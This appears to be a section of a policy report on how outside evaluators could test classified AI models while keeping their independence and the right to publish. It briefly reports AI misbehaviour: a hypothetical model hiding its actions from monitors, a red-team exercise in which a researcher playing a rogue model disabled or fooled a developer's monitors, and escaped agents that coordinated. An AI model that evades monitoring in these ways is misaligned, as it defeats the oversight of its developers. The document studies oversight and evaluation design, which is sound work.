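Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as in more established industries. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR arguably does not meet the operational criterion, since it works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers.

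The table compares these arrangements with a cleared METR team, assuming that an agency sponsored the team and that METR refused the agency's money as it refuses developers' money.

| | JASON | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | METR inside Anthropic | METR with clearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Agencies, for each study | Congress | Donors, with free model use from developers | Donors |
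| Who chooses the questions | Agencies propose, and JASON may decline | Congress for major weapons, and the director for others | METR, within the access Anthropic allows | METR and the sponsoring agency |
| Who can end the work | The sponsoring agency | The president can dismiss the director, and the secretary can cut the staff | Anthropic | The sponsor, the agency with the model, or the president |
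| Where it can go next | Other agencies and universities | Nowhere | Other developers | Unclassified models |

METR would find it harder to stay independent of a government than of Anthropic. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could explain why in public, and OpenAI or Google might offer it access to show that they were more open to scrutiny. But a government could bar METR from every classified model in the country at once and forbid it to describe what it had found.

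The law does favour the cleared evaluator in one respect, though, because the First Amendment restrains the government but not private companies. Anthropic could lawfully end METR's access over a report it disliked, as long as it kept to their contract, whereas Zaid persuaded a judge that the government could not punish him for the clients he chose. Having to rely on this protection would not be ideal, but it is more than evaluators have now.

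### Which protections would help

Suppose the Energy Department sponsored a METR team to test a model that the Defense Department ran. Six months into a two-year contract, the team found that the model sometimes hid its actions from the people monitoring it. Defense officials disputed the finding and wanted the team removed.

The two-year term would not help much by itself. The government can normally end a federal contract early for its own convenience, paying only for the work done and some closing costs. Congress could limit the reasons for ending the contract early, but officials could still wait for the term to run out. Fixed terms also protect officials less than they used to. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court sided with the president over the power to dismiss members of independent commissions. Lawfare, a national security law publication, concludes that the decision rules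 out an AI agency free from presidential control. A president could probably also dismiss members of a board modelled on the one that inspects nuclear weapons plants.

Funding set by statute would matter more to a government body than to METR, which could pay its staff from donations. It would work best if Congress also set a minimum staff size, so that nobody could cut the body's staff as Hegseth cut the weapons tester's. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators so that developers no longer chose or paid them. Using FFRDCs would have a similar effect. Either would reduce evaluators' dependence on companies, but neither money nor accreditation would stop the Defense Department from removing them from an access list.

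The Energy Department's sponsorship would help at first, because the Defense Department could not cancel another department's contract and the team could keep its clearances and other work. JASON survived in 2002 and 2019 because it could find another sponsor. But the Defense Department would still control the model, and a president could overrule both departments with one memorandum, like the one in which Trump told every agency to revoke Zaid's clearance.

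A sponsor outside the executive branch would be harder to overrule. The obvious candidate is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and already handles classified material. Its head serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. The GAO could hire evaluators or engage them as advisers. It has a legal right to agencies' records, but it can't sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence, and that exception might well cover an intelligence agency's model. The executive branch would probably also argue that it could decide who saw its secrets.

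A right to report to Congress would be the most useful protection in this example, if the team could use it without anyone's permission. Existing law shows why that condition matters. Intelligence employees and contractors can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019, the acting intelligence director did not forward the complaint from Zaid's client by that deadline, after government lawyers advised that the law did not require him to. Congress received the complaint only after the delay became public.

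The weapons tester's arrangement is better because Congress gets the annual report directly. If METR's contract required it to send its full classified findings to the agency and the committees on the same day, Defense officials could still remove the team, but the committees would already have the findings. The committees could then ask why the team was removed, and could also withhold money for the model. For a waived SAP, the findings might reach only a few members, who would need cleared technical staff to understand them.

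Congress could go further and authorise court review, an option Blackmun's opinion in *Egan* left open. Federal law already forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for certain protected disclosures, but it allows appeals only within the government, not in court. A new law could protect evaluators' findings in the same way, require a hearing before an agency removed a team mid-test, and let a judge review the decision in private. If the appeals court accepts the government's argument in Zaid's case, officials might claim that even Congress couldn't authorise this review.

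Congress would find it hard to write a law that made the Defense Department invite METR to test its next model, but it could require the department to use outside evaluators chosen by someone else, perhaps the GAO or a panel of scientists. The evaluators would then have less reason to worry about pleasing the department.

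## How much could still be reported to the public

METR ran its first pilot tests, on GPT-4 and an early Claude model, under nondisclosure agreements. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It has since won much better terms by negotiating with companies, which can release any of their own information they like. An evaluator of a classified model would have to negotiate with the government instead, and criminal law would limit what it could publish.

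### What companies let METR publish

The broadest example so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, which covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR confidential information about how its staff used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought.

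METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes some of the evidence. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which stood in for a model's written reasoning.

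METR and the companies agreed on a three-step process for publication:

1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
3. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for notice and not for approval.

No company could veto the final text, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements that required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. However, a company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also withdraw silently at any time before it approved the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part, received a bad private report and left.

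METR also left out some material that nobody had redacted, including some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says it made some of its choices because it needs good working relationships with the companies.

METR can still publish fairly blunt criticism. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In one of them, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

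### The November assessment

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is a harder test of how much an evaluator can disclose. METR wanted to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes.

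METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The published calculation uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

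Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a right that appears broader than the one in the terms for employee-like access it announced in October. It used this right to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could accelerate other AI developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

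METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe without giving away the secret. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Readers can tell from these disclosures which conclusions they have to take on trust, though they can't reconstruct the missing evidence.

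Outsiders could also dispute the part that METR did publish. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that METR credits AI with the effect of both in its figure. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so doubling labour alone multiplies progress by about 1.46, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Someone who sees progress double could therefore give AI too much credit. The redacted data might help settle the disagreement, but only METR and Anthropic can use them.

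In another part of the project, METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

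Redactions had mattered much less in METR's earlier work. According to Sato, a METR staff member, the redactions in its GPT-5 evaluation covered parts of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background, and did not affect the conclusions. In October 2025, METR judged that Anthropic was justified, on balance, in the redactions it made to its own pilot risk report. Redactions probably came to matter more mainly because the subject changed. An evaluator can describe a model's bad behaviour without revealing how the company trained it, but most of the evidence about how fast a company is improving its training methods is a trade secret.

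The same would apply to a government's model. An evaluator could probably say more about whether the model deceived its operators than about how well it broke into foreign networks.

### A British committee asks for the full text

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, gave Anthropic a week to hand over METR's unredacted report or justify each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). The committee had just published a report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists weak legal powers over model access and a lack of independent verification among the gaps in British regulation.

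Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), replying for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

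Byrne wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. In his letter, also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) recognised the case for leaving commercially sensitive material out of the public version, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. This is a strong reply to the reason Anthropic gave, because a rival developer would gain nothing from a copy that stayed with the committee. Anthropic would have to argue that the committee might leak it.

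Congress might have more success. Mowshowitz (2026) suggested in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and everything else the company knows on the subject. Commercial sensitivity doesn't by itself excuse a company from a congressional subpoena.

If the US government had classified the missing passages, Anthropic could not have given Byrne a copy without its permission. US officials would probably have preferred to deal with the British government or with Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members are allowed to see secret material. The committee that oversees AI companies might then never have learned what METR found.

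### Criminal penalties and prepublication review

Evaluators are used to keeping secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. If a METR researcher leaked a company's secrets, the company could sue and METR could lose its access to future models.

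Leaking classified results could also put the researcher in prison. The United States has no single law against disclosing classified information, but several laws cover most of what an evaluator would learn. The Espionage Act of 1917 protects national defence information. A later provision, which could easily apply to an NSA model, protects classified information about codes and communications intelligence. Each allows up to ten years in prison per offence. American courts have not let defendants argue that a leak was justified because the public needed to know. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, which also covers government contractors, provides no public-interest defence either.

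The government can also control what cleared people publish later. The agreements people sign to gain access to SCI or a special access program require them to submit related writing for prepublication review. Officials check the draft and mark anything they consider classified. The author can negotiate or appeal and, if that fails, ask a court whether the government properly classified the disputed passages. Officials are supposed to remove only classified information, but the author has to wait for the review to finish before publishing.

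The leading case is *Snepp v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1980. Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information. The Court ruled six to three, without hearing oral argument, that Snepp had broken his agreement and had to hand over all his profits. The duty to submit therefore applies even to a manuscript that contains nothing classified.

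Later challenges have mostly failed. In *Edgar v. Haines*, five former officials argued that the review system had vague standards and no firm deadlines. One of them, the former Navy investigator Mark Fallon, had written a book on the abuse of prisoners. The Pentagon took about eight months to review it and demanded 113 redactions. A federal appeals court upheld the system in 2021, relying heavily on *Snepp*, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

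The dispute over John Bolton's memoir is more worrying for an evaluator with unfavorable findings. Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, submitted the manuscript in December 2019. After four months of revisions, Ellen Knight, the career official reviewing it, concluded that it no longer contained classified information. A political appointee then reviewed it again and decided that it did. Knight's lawyer later alleged that political appointees had interfered in the review. A judge refused to stop the book, mainly because copies were already all over the country, but thought Bolton had probably broken his agreement. The government dropped the case in 2021, under the next president.

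The same problem could affect an evaluator's ordinary work. Suppose a METR researcher tested a secret model for deception and then wanted to publish an article about deception in commercial models. The researcher would probably have to submit the article for review before publication, because reviewers would want to check that none of its ideas came from the secret tests. If six of METR's 25 technical staff had this kind of access, all six might need permission to publish on the subjects they knew best.

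METR could keep the cleared team separate, as it already does for unreleased models. The rest of the staff could then publish freely, but without help from the colleagues who had seen the most advanced systems.

### When the test itself is secret

METR can now list a company's reviews on its website even when the company has redacted most of the evidence. If the model belonged to an unacknowledged special access program, METR might not be allowed to reveal that it had tested anything. The government has withheld all the records Protect Democracy requested about the 2026 testing framework, although the framework's existence was public knowledge.

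A simple example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose one in five government models has a serious hidden problem. Evaluators fail 80% of the bad models and wrongly fail 10% of the good ones, and the government publishes only favourable verdicts. The public could then reason as follows:

- If the government publishes a favourable verdict, the chance that the model has a serious problem falls from 20% to about 5%.
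- If the public knows that evaluators tested a model but the government publishes no verdict, the chance rises to about 67%.
- If evaluators test only half of the models and the public doesn't know which, the absence of a verdict raises the chance to only 29%.

If the government hid which models it had tested, it could make it hard for the public to tell a withheld bad verdict from a model that was never tested. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that officials can't pressure evaluators into changing a verdict. But it suggests that a public record of which models had been tested would be valuable even without the results. De Mooy's proposed annual totals would help less, because nobody could match a missing verdict to a particular model.

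### The Skipjack review

The US government has already asked outsiders to examine a secret system and publish their findings. In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting police with legal authority listen in. The chip used Skipjack, a cipher the NSA designed and classified Secret. Cryptographers usually trust a cipher only after many people have tried to break it, so the White House promised to let respected outside experts study Skipjack and report publicly.

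Five experts took part:

- Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories
- Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University
- Stephen Kent of BBN Communications
- David Maher of AT&T
- Walter Tuchman of the computer company Amperif

They were not all equally independent. Sandia is a government-owned laboratory, and Maher was working on AT&T's telephone security device, which used the chip.

The group met for three days in June at the Supercomputing Research Center of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which Liu has proposed as a possible AI assessor. Skipjack's designer explained how the cipher worked and why, and the head of the NSA team that had evaluated it described the results. The reviewers then divided the work. Brickell specified a set of tests, and Denning ran these and other tests at the NSA with help from its staff. Kent compared Skipjack with secret NSA ciphers that he already knew.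 Tuchman looked at how well the chip resisted attempts to take it apart and copy it. The group met again in July and published an interim report on 28 July, 103 days after the White House announcement.

The reviewers saw no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every possible key. They also saw no significant risk that a faster method of attack would break it. They found that Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping its design secret, although they accepted that the government had to classify the design for law enforcement and intelligence reasons.

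The reviewers showed their reasoning for the first conclusion. Skipjack had an 80-bit key, while DES, the standard cipher of the time, had a 56-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying them all would take 2^24 times as much work, or about 17 million times. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for breaking Skipjack this way to become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993. Anyone could check this without knowing how the cipher worked. For the conclusion about shortcuts, the public had to trust the reviewers, who relied a good deal on the NSA because in a few weeks they could check and add to the agency's analysis but not repeat years of work.

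### What the reviewers got right and what they left out

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a serious flaw in the system around the cipher. Each device sent a block of data, called the Law Enforcement Access Field, with the encrypted message. The field contained the device's serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that conversation. To read the message, the police would use the serial number to request the device's own key from two government bodies that each held half of it. To prevent cheating, the receiving chip was supposed to refuse to decrypt any message whose field failed a built-in check.

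The check was only 16 bits long, so a random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze found that someone could generate fake fields and test them on their own device until one worked, which took about 42 minutes on average with a prototype card. The user would then have the full strength of Skipjack with a field that was useless to the police. This was too slow to set up an ordinary telephone call but practical for email or stored files.

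Blaze did not need to know how the Skipjack cipher worked, because he had a device to experiment with and knew roughly how the system around the cipher fitted together. An evaluator with black-box access to a commercial model can work in a similar way.

The flaw did not contradict the reviewers' verdict, because their interim report covered only the cipher. NSA staff had briefed them on the access field, but they left that and the rest of the system for a final report, which does not appear to have been published. People who read only that the experts had approved Skipjack could easily have thought the approval covered the whole system.

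The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, and within days outside cryptographers had published attacks on weakened versions. Skipjack scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds, and Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon found an attack on a version with 31. It was only modestly faster than trying every key, so it had little practical use. As of a 2009 paper, there was still no known attack on all 32 rounds that was faster than trying every key.

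The reviewers' conclusion about shortcut attacks therefore held up well, as did their conclusion that Skipjack's security didn't depend on keeping the cipher secret. Their forecast about key length looks a little optimistic, since US government standards stopped allowing Skipjack for new encryption after 2010. That doesn't prove the forecast wrong, though, because standards bodies prefer to replace ciphers well before anyone can break them.

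The verdict didn't mention that the cipher might have a thin safety margin, as an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds suggests. Many users would have wanted to know this. The five reviewers either missed it or didn't think it was important enough to report. Once the design was public, a much larger group of people found it quickly.

A verdict on an AI model would be harder to get right than one on a cipher. A cipher's design fits on a few pages and doesn't change, and cryptographers agree on what counts as breaking one. But an agency might fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools a week after the evaluators left. For their verdict to be useful, the evaluators would have to say which version they had tested, with which tools and safeguards, and which dangers they had not looked for.

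### Publishing bad news

The Skipjack reviewers gave the government a result it wanted, so the case is weak evidence that the government would let evaluators publish an unfavourable one. The GAO's October 2018 report on the cybersecurity of American weapons is a better example, because it was very critical and drew on several years of test results, many of them classified. In one test, two people needed only an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. The GAO published this without naming the weapon and gave Congress the classified details separately.

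However, the GAO works for Congress, and it was describing many weapons at once. If the government had only one frontier model, an evaluator couldn't hide which model had failed. Officials could reasonably object that even a one-sentence verdict would reveal a weakness to adversaries.

An evaluator would do best to agree on the wording of the public verdict with officials before the test. Officials could approve a short list of possible verdicts, such as Liu's three options of above the threshold, below it or undetermined, and promise to publish whichever one applied. They would then have to decide whether each verdict revealed a secret before they knew whether the result would embarrass them. The evaluator could also ask for a fixed deadline for the security review and the right to refuse to sign a verdict that officials had rewritten. Even with these terms in a contract, the government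 could still classify the result later, but it would find that harder to explain.

Permission to tell readers that information has been removed should be the easiest thing to obtain. The GAO often publishes versions of classified reports with a notice that officials have removed information, and Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee marks cuts in its public reports with asterisks. METR's terms with Anthropic went further by also letting METR reveal whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. A government could accept the same condition for any program whose existence it already admits.

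Officials could also agree to release more later. Executive Order 13526 requires them to set a date or event for declassification when they first classify something, usually no more than 10 years away and at most 25 in ordinary cases. They could choose the model's retirement as the event. Outsiders could then check the evaluators' conclusions, as cryptographers did with Skipjack, though too late to affect decisions about that model.

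The table shows what a cleared evaluator could probably publish about its tests at each degree of state control, assuming that a private developer permits publication and the government allows whatever wouldn't reveal secrets.

| | Government reviews a private model | Copy on a classified network | State-owned developer, secret models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Yes for the evaluator's own tests; no for the classified benchmark | A general description, without tests based on secret data | A brief outline, if the government admits the model exists |
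| Score | Yes for the evaluator's own tests; classified scores only if officials declassify them | Usually only for the commercial version | Very unlikely |
| Verdict | Yes, if based on unclassified evidence | Possibly a short statement agreed in advance | Possible for an acknowledged program; otherwise no |
| Dissent | Yes, if based on unclassified evidence | In general terms, after prepublication review; details only to cleared officials and members of Congress | Probably only to cleared officials and members of Congress |
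| Notice of redaction | Yes | Yes, if officials agree to it beforehand | Only if the government acknowledges the program |

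## Whether tests could be run without revealing the secrets

An uncleared evaluator can't see a classified model but can still write tests for it. A cleared person, or a machine that nobody can look inside, could run those tests and send back an approved result. Evaluators could also check a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, or study an unclassified model that closely resembles the classified one.

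### A cleared operator runs the tests

The simplest arrangement needs a cleared operator, such as one of the FFRDCs in Liu's proposal, and a cleared auditor who does not work for the operator. It also uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same one. The steps would be:

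1. The evaluator puts the tests, the scoring code and the rules for failed runs into one file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the tests and confirming the guess.
2. The evaluator sends the file to the operator, who checks it for malicious code and copies it onto the classified system.
3. The operator runs the tests on the secret model and keeps full logs.
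4. The operator digitally signs a statement containing the scores, the hash of the tests and a hash of the model's weights.
5. A security official decides whether to release the statement.
6. The auditor later recalculates the hash of the file on the classified system, compares it with the published one and checks the logs.

A matching hash shows that nobody changed the tests, but not that the operator ran them properly. An operator who wanted a good result could run them five times and report the best score, or use a more cautious version of the model than the one in service. The auditor would have to catch this in the logs, so the scheme depends more on complete logs and an independent auditor than on cryptography. The GAO would be a plausible auditor.

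A score out of 300 has 301 possible values, so it reveals only about 8 bits of information (log₂ 301 ≈ 8.2), while the weights of a large model take up trillions of bits. Officials would worry more about what the score meant, since an adversary might learn from a poor result on a hacking test which attacks the model could not carry out.

The evaluator takes a risk too, because the operator sees the tests and could pass them to the people who train the model. To limit the damage, the evaluator could publish hashes of ten sets of tests, let a public lottery decide which set the operator receives, and keep the other nine secret.

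The NNSA and Anthropic divided the work on their nuclear classifier in a similar way, with each side handling the material it was allowed to see. But no government appears to have published a secret model's score on tests that an uncleared group wrote.

### What 300 trials can show

Suppose the operator runs 300 independent trials of a test for sabotage and reports no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

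p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below about 1%, which still allows for nearly 10,000 failures in a million tasks. The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 3,000 trials without a failure would lower it to about 0.1%.

Readers can work this out only if they know how many trials there were and how many the model failed. They learn much less from a bare "pass", as the table shows.

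| What the operator publishes | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| No failures in 300 trials | 1.0% |
| A pass, with at most 15 failures allowed in 300 | 7.6% |
| A pass, with at most 60 failures allowed in 300 | 24% |
| A pass, with a secret limit | None that a reader can calculate |

The bound for each pass with a known limit is based on the worst result the limit allows. If the limit is 15 failures, a model that fails 3% of the time has about a 98% chance of passing. A model that fails once in 1,000 tasks is almost certain to pass, so readers could not tell the two models apart.

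When the limit is secret, as in the 2026 programme, readers have to trust whoever chose it. Before a test, officials could publish the limit and the number of trials, which would help considerably even if they kept the exact score secret.

### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. In a step called attestation, the hardware calculates hashes of the software it has loaded and signs them with a key built into the chip. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research group FAR.AI, modern processors and some AI chips already support attestation. The model's owner and the evaluator can each check the signature before one sends in the encrypted model and the other sends in the encrypted tests.

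*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI that used no real secrets. GPT-2, a 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's tests. A researcher wrote the test code using made-up data in the same format, and both organisations reviewed and approved it before the enclave ran it.

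The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, so people spent nearly all the time agreeing on what to run. The trial showed that two organisations could approve a joint test, but it gave very little evidence of how well the method would work on a large model.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a system that also gives the public a record of the test (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). The enclave runs the tests, produces a single overall result and signs a statement linking that result to hashes of the model and the tests. The statement goes into a public log. Someone who later uses the model through another enclave can check that it is the one that was tested.

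They tried it with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which they had compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The enclave ran on an ordinary processor and produced 1.84 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a second, against 202 for an uncompressed copy on a graphics chip (GPU). The enclave would take nearly two days to write 300 answers of 1,000 tokens. Each token also cost about 48 times as much, mostly because of the ordinary processor, since the enclave itself only about doubled the cost.

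Enclaves on GPUs are much more efficient. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements in which protection reduced an Nvidia H100's output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes tests in August 2026 that involved real secrets on both sides. The auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used OpenMined's software to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in GPU enclaves. AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks, and the Singapore institute used its own. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

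Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller commercial models, and Google has not published its size. The pilots are still good evidence that a company will put a proprietary model into an enclave for outsiders to test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) suggests the method could be particularly useful for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. CAISI's research agreement with OpenMined also covers evaluations of this kind, and NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

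A classified model would need stricter terms. An agency would not let an uncleared evaluator read the model's responses, so the enclave would have to return only an overall score, as the Cambridge system did. The agency might also refuse to run tests it could not read, because a dishonest evaluator could write code that hid a few bits of secret information in each score, then run it many times. Officials could limit the number of runs, or inspect the code and leave only the prompts hidden.

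The evaluator would also have to trust the hardware while an intelligence agency had physical control of it. Researchers have broken into enclaves before, sometimes by measuring indirect signals such as timing. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several makers, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. But the secrets could then leak if any one chip had a flaw.

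### Proofs that a model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that a particular set of weights produced a given answer from a given prompt. The owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash and prevents anyone from swapping them later. Software then produces a proof with each answer, which anyone can check against the commitment without seeing the weights.

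In November, Anthropic released a system of this kind called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently cannot tell whether an answer came from the model they asked for. A service relaying their requests could substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could alter the text. Anthropic also thinks such proofs could help check compliance with agreements to pace AI development.

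*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system, summarises FlashProve's main test. Anthropic used a version of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. One H100 GPU proved passages of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens a second, and each proof was about 18.8 megabytes. At that rate, proofs for 300 exchanges of 1,024 tokens would take about 46 minutes.

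This is much larger than any model of known size in the published enclave trials. But proving is still slow. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to read the same text, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times. An agency could probably accept this for a few hundred short tests. Tests of AI agents are harder, because one task can run to many thousands of tokens, far more than in Anthropic's test.

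FlashProve also proves less than an evaluator might want:

- By default, each proof covers only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard.
- It does not check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that many services use.
- If someone cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes.
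- It covers a version of the model that does all its arithmetic in whole numbers. On two sets of text, this version's preferred next token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions.

Two newer systems address some of these problems. One, Solberg's Sable, covers a whole reply, including sampling, and takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text. It was tested on models with up to about 32 billion parameters. Its proofs leak a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Sable is unsuitable for a secret model.

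Song's FlashProve-Next checks a random sample of the model's ordinary calculations while keeping the weights hidden. As in the 300-trial example, if a fraction σ of the work is wrong, k random checks catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k. The default settings use 315 checks and are designed to catch a provider only when at least half the work is wrong. Catching a provider that gets a tenth of the work wrong takes 2,073 checks.

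For a classified model, a proof could stop an operator from secretly testing a different model. It would not show that the model was safe, or that the agency was using the same model elsewhere. The public also couldn't check a proof about a classified answer without seeing the answer. Either a cleared auditor would have to check it, or the proof would have to cover the scoring as well, so that officials could publish only the score.

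### An unclassified sibling

A government could instead give outsiders a sibling model, built in the same way as the secret one but without the secret data. Evaluators could then read its chain of thought, examine its activations, fine-tune it and publish what they found. This would give them far more access than any other option, but to a different model.

The Cambridge experiment gives a rough idea of how much a small difference between models can matter. The compressed Llama model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, and the uncompressed version 58.9%. Their rates of toxic answers were much closer, at 2.4% and 2.6%. A sibling may therefore be a good guide to one kind of behaviour but not another. Training on secret data could also change a model much more than compression does.

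A cleared operator could measure the gap between the two models by giving both the same unclassified tests. If they got the same verdict in all 300 independent trials, the rate at which they disagreed on similar tasks would probably be below 1%. The trials would not measure disagreement on tasks that depended on the secret data, and officials would have to run those tests themselves.

An enclave could also certify that a government had made the sibling from the secret model by a stated procedure. The method would be the same as in the Cambridge design, where an enclave can compress a model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions.

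Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a way of training a model so that knowledge with both peaceful and dangerous uses stays in separate modules, which developers can switch off. If secret knowledge could be kept in one module, outsiders might be able to study the rest of the model. But officials would need strong evidence that none of that knowledge had spread to the other modules, and evaluators might miss behaviour that appeared only when all the modules were on.

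### What a fixed test would miss

Evaluators often learn most by following up on something unexpected. METR and Redwood Research read transcripts and worked out how OpenAI's escaped agents had coordinated. They would have learned almost nothing about this from a score on a fixed set of tests. With an operator or an enclave, each follow-up question could require new tests and another security review.

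Evaluators can plan for some surprises. For example, they could instruct the operator to run a second set of tests if the model failed more than five trials of the first. It would be better to have a cleared specialist read the transcripts and decide what to try next, even if that person could tell the outside team very little.

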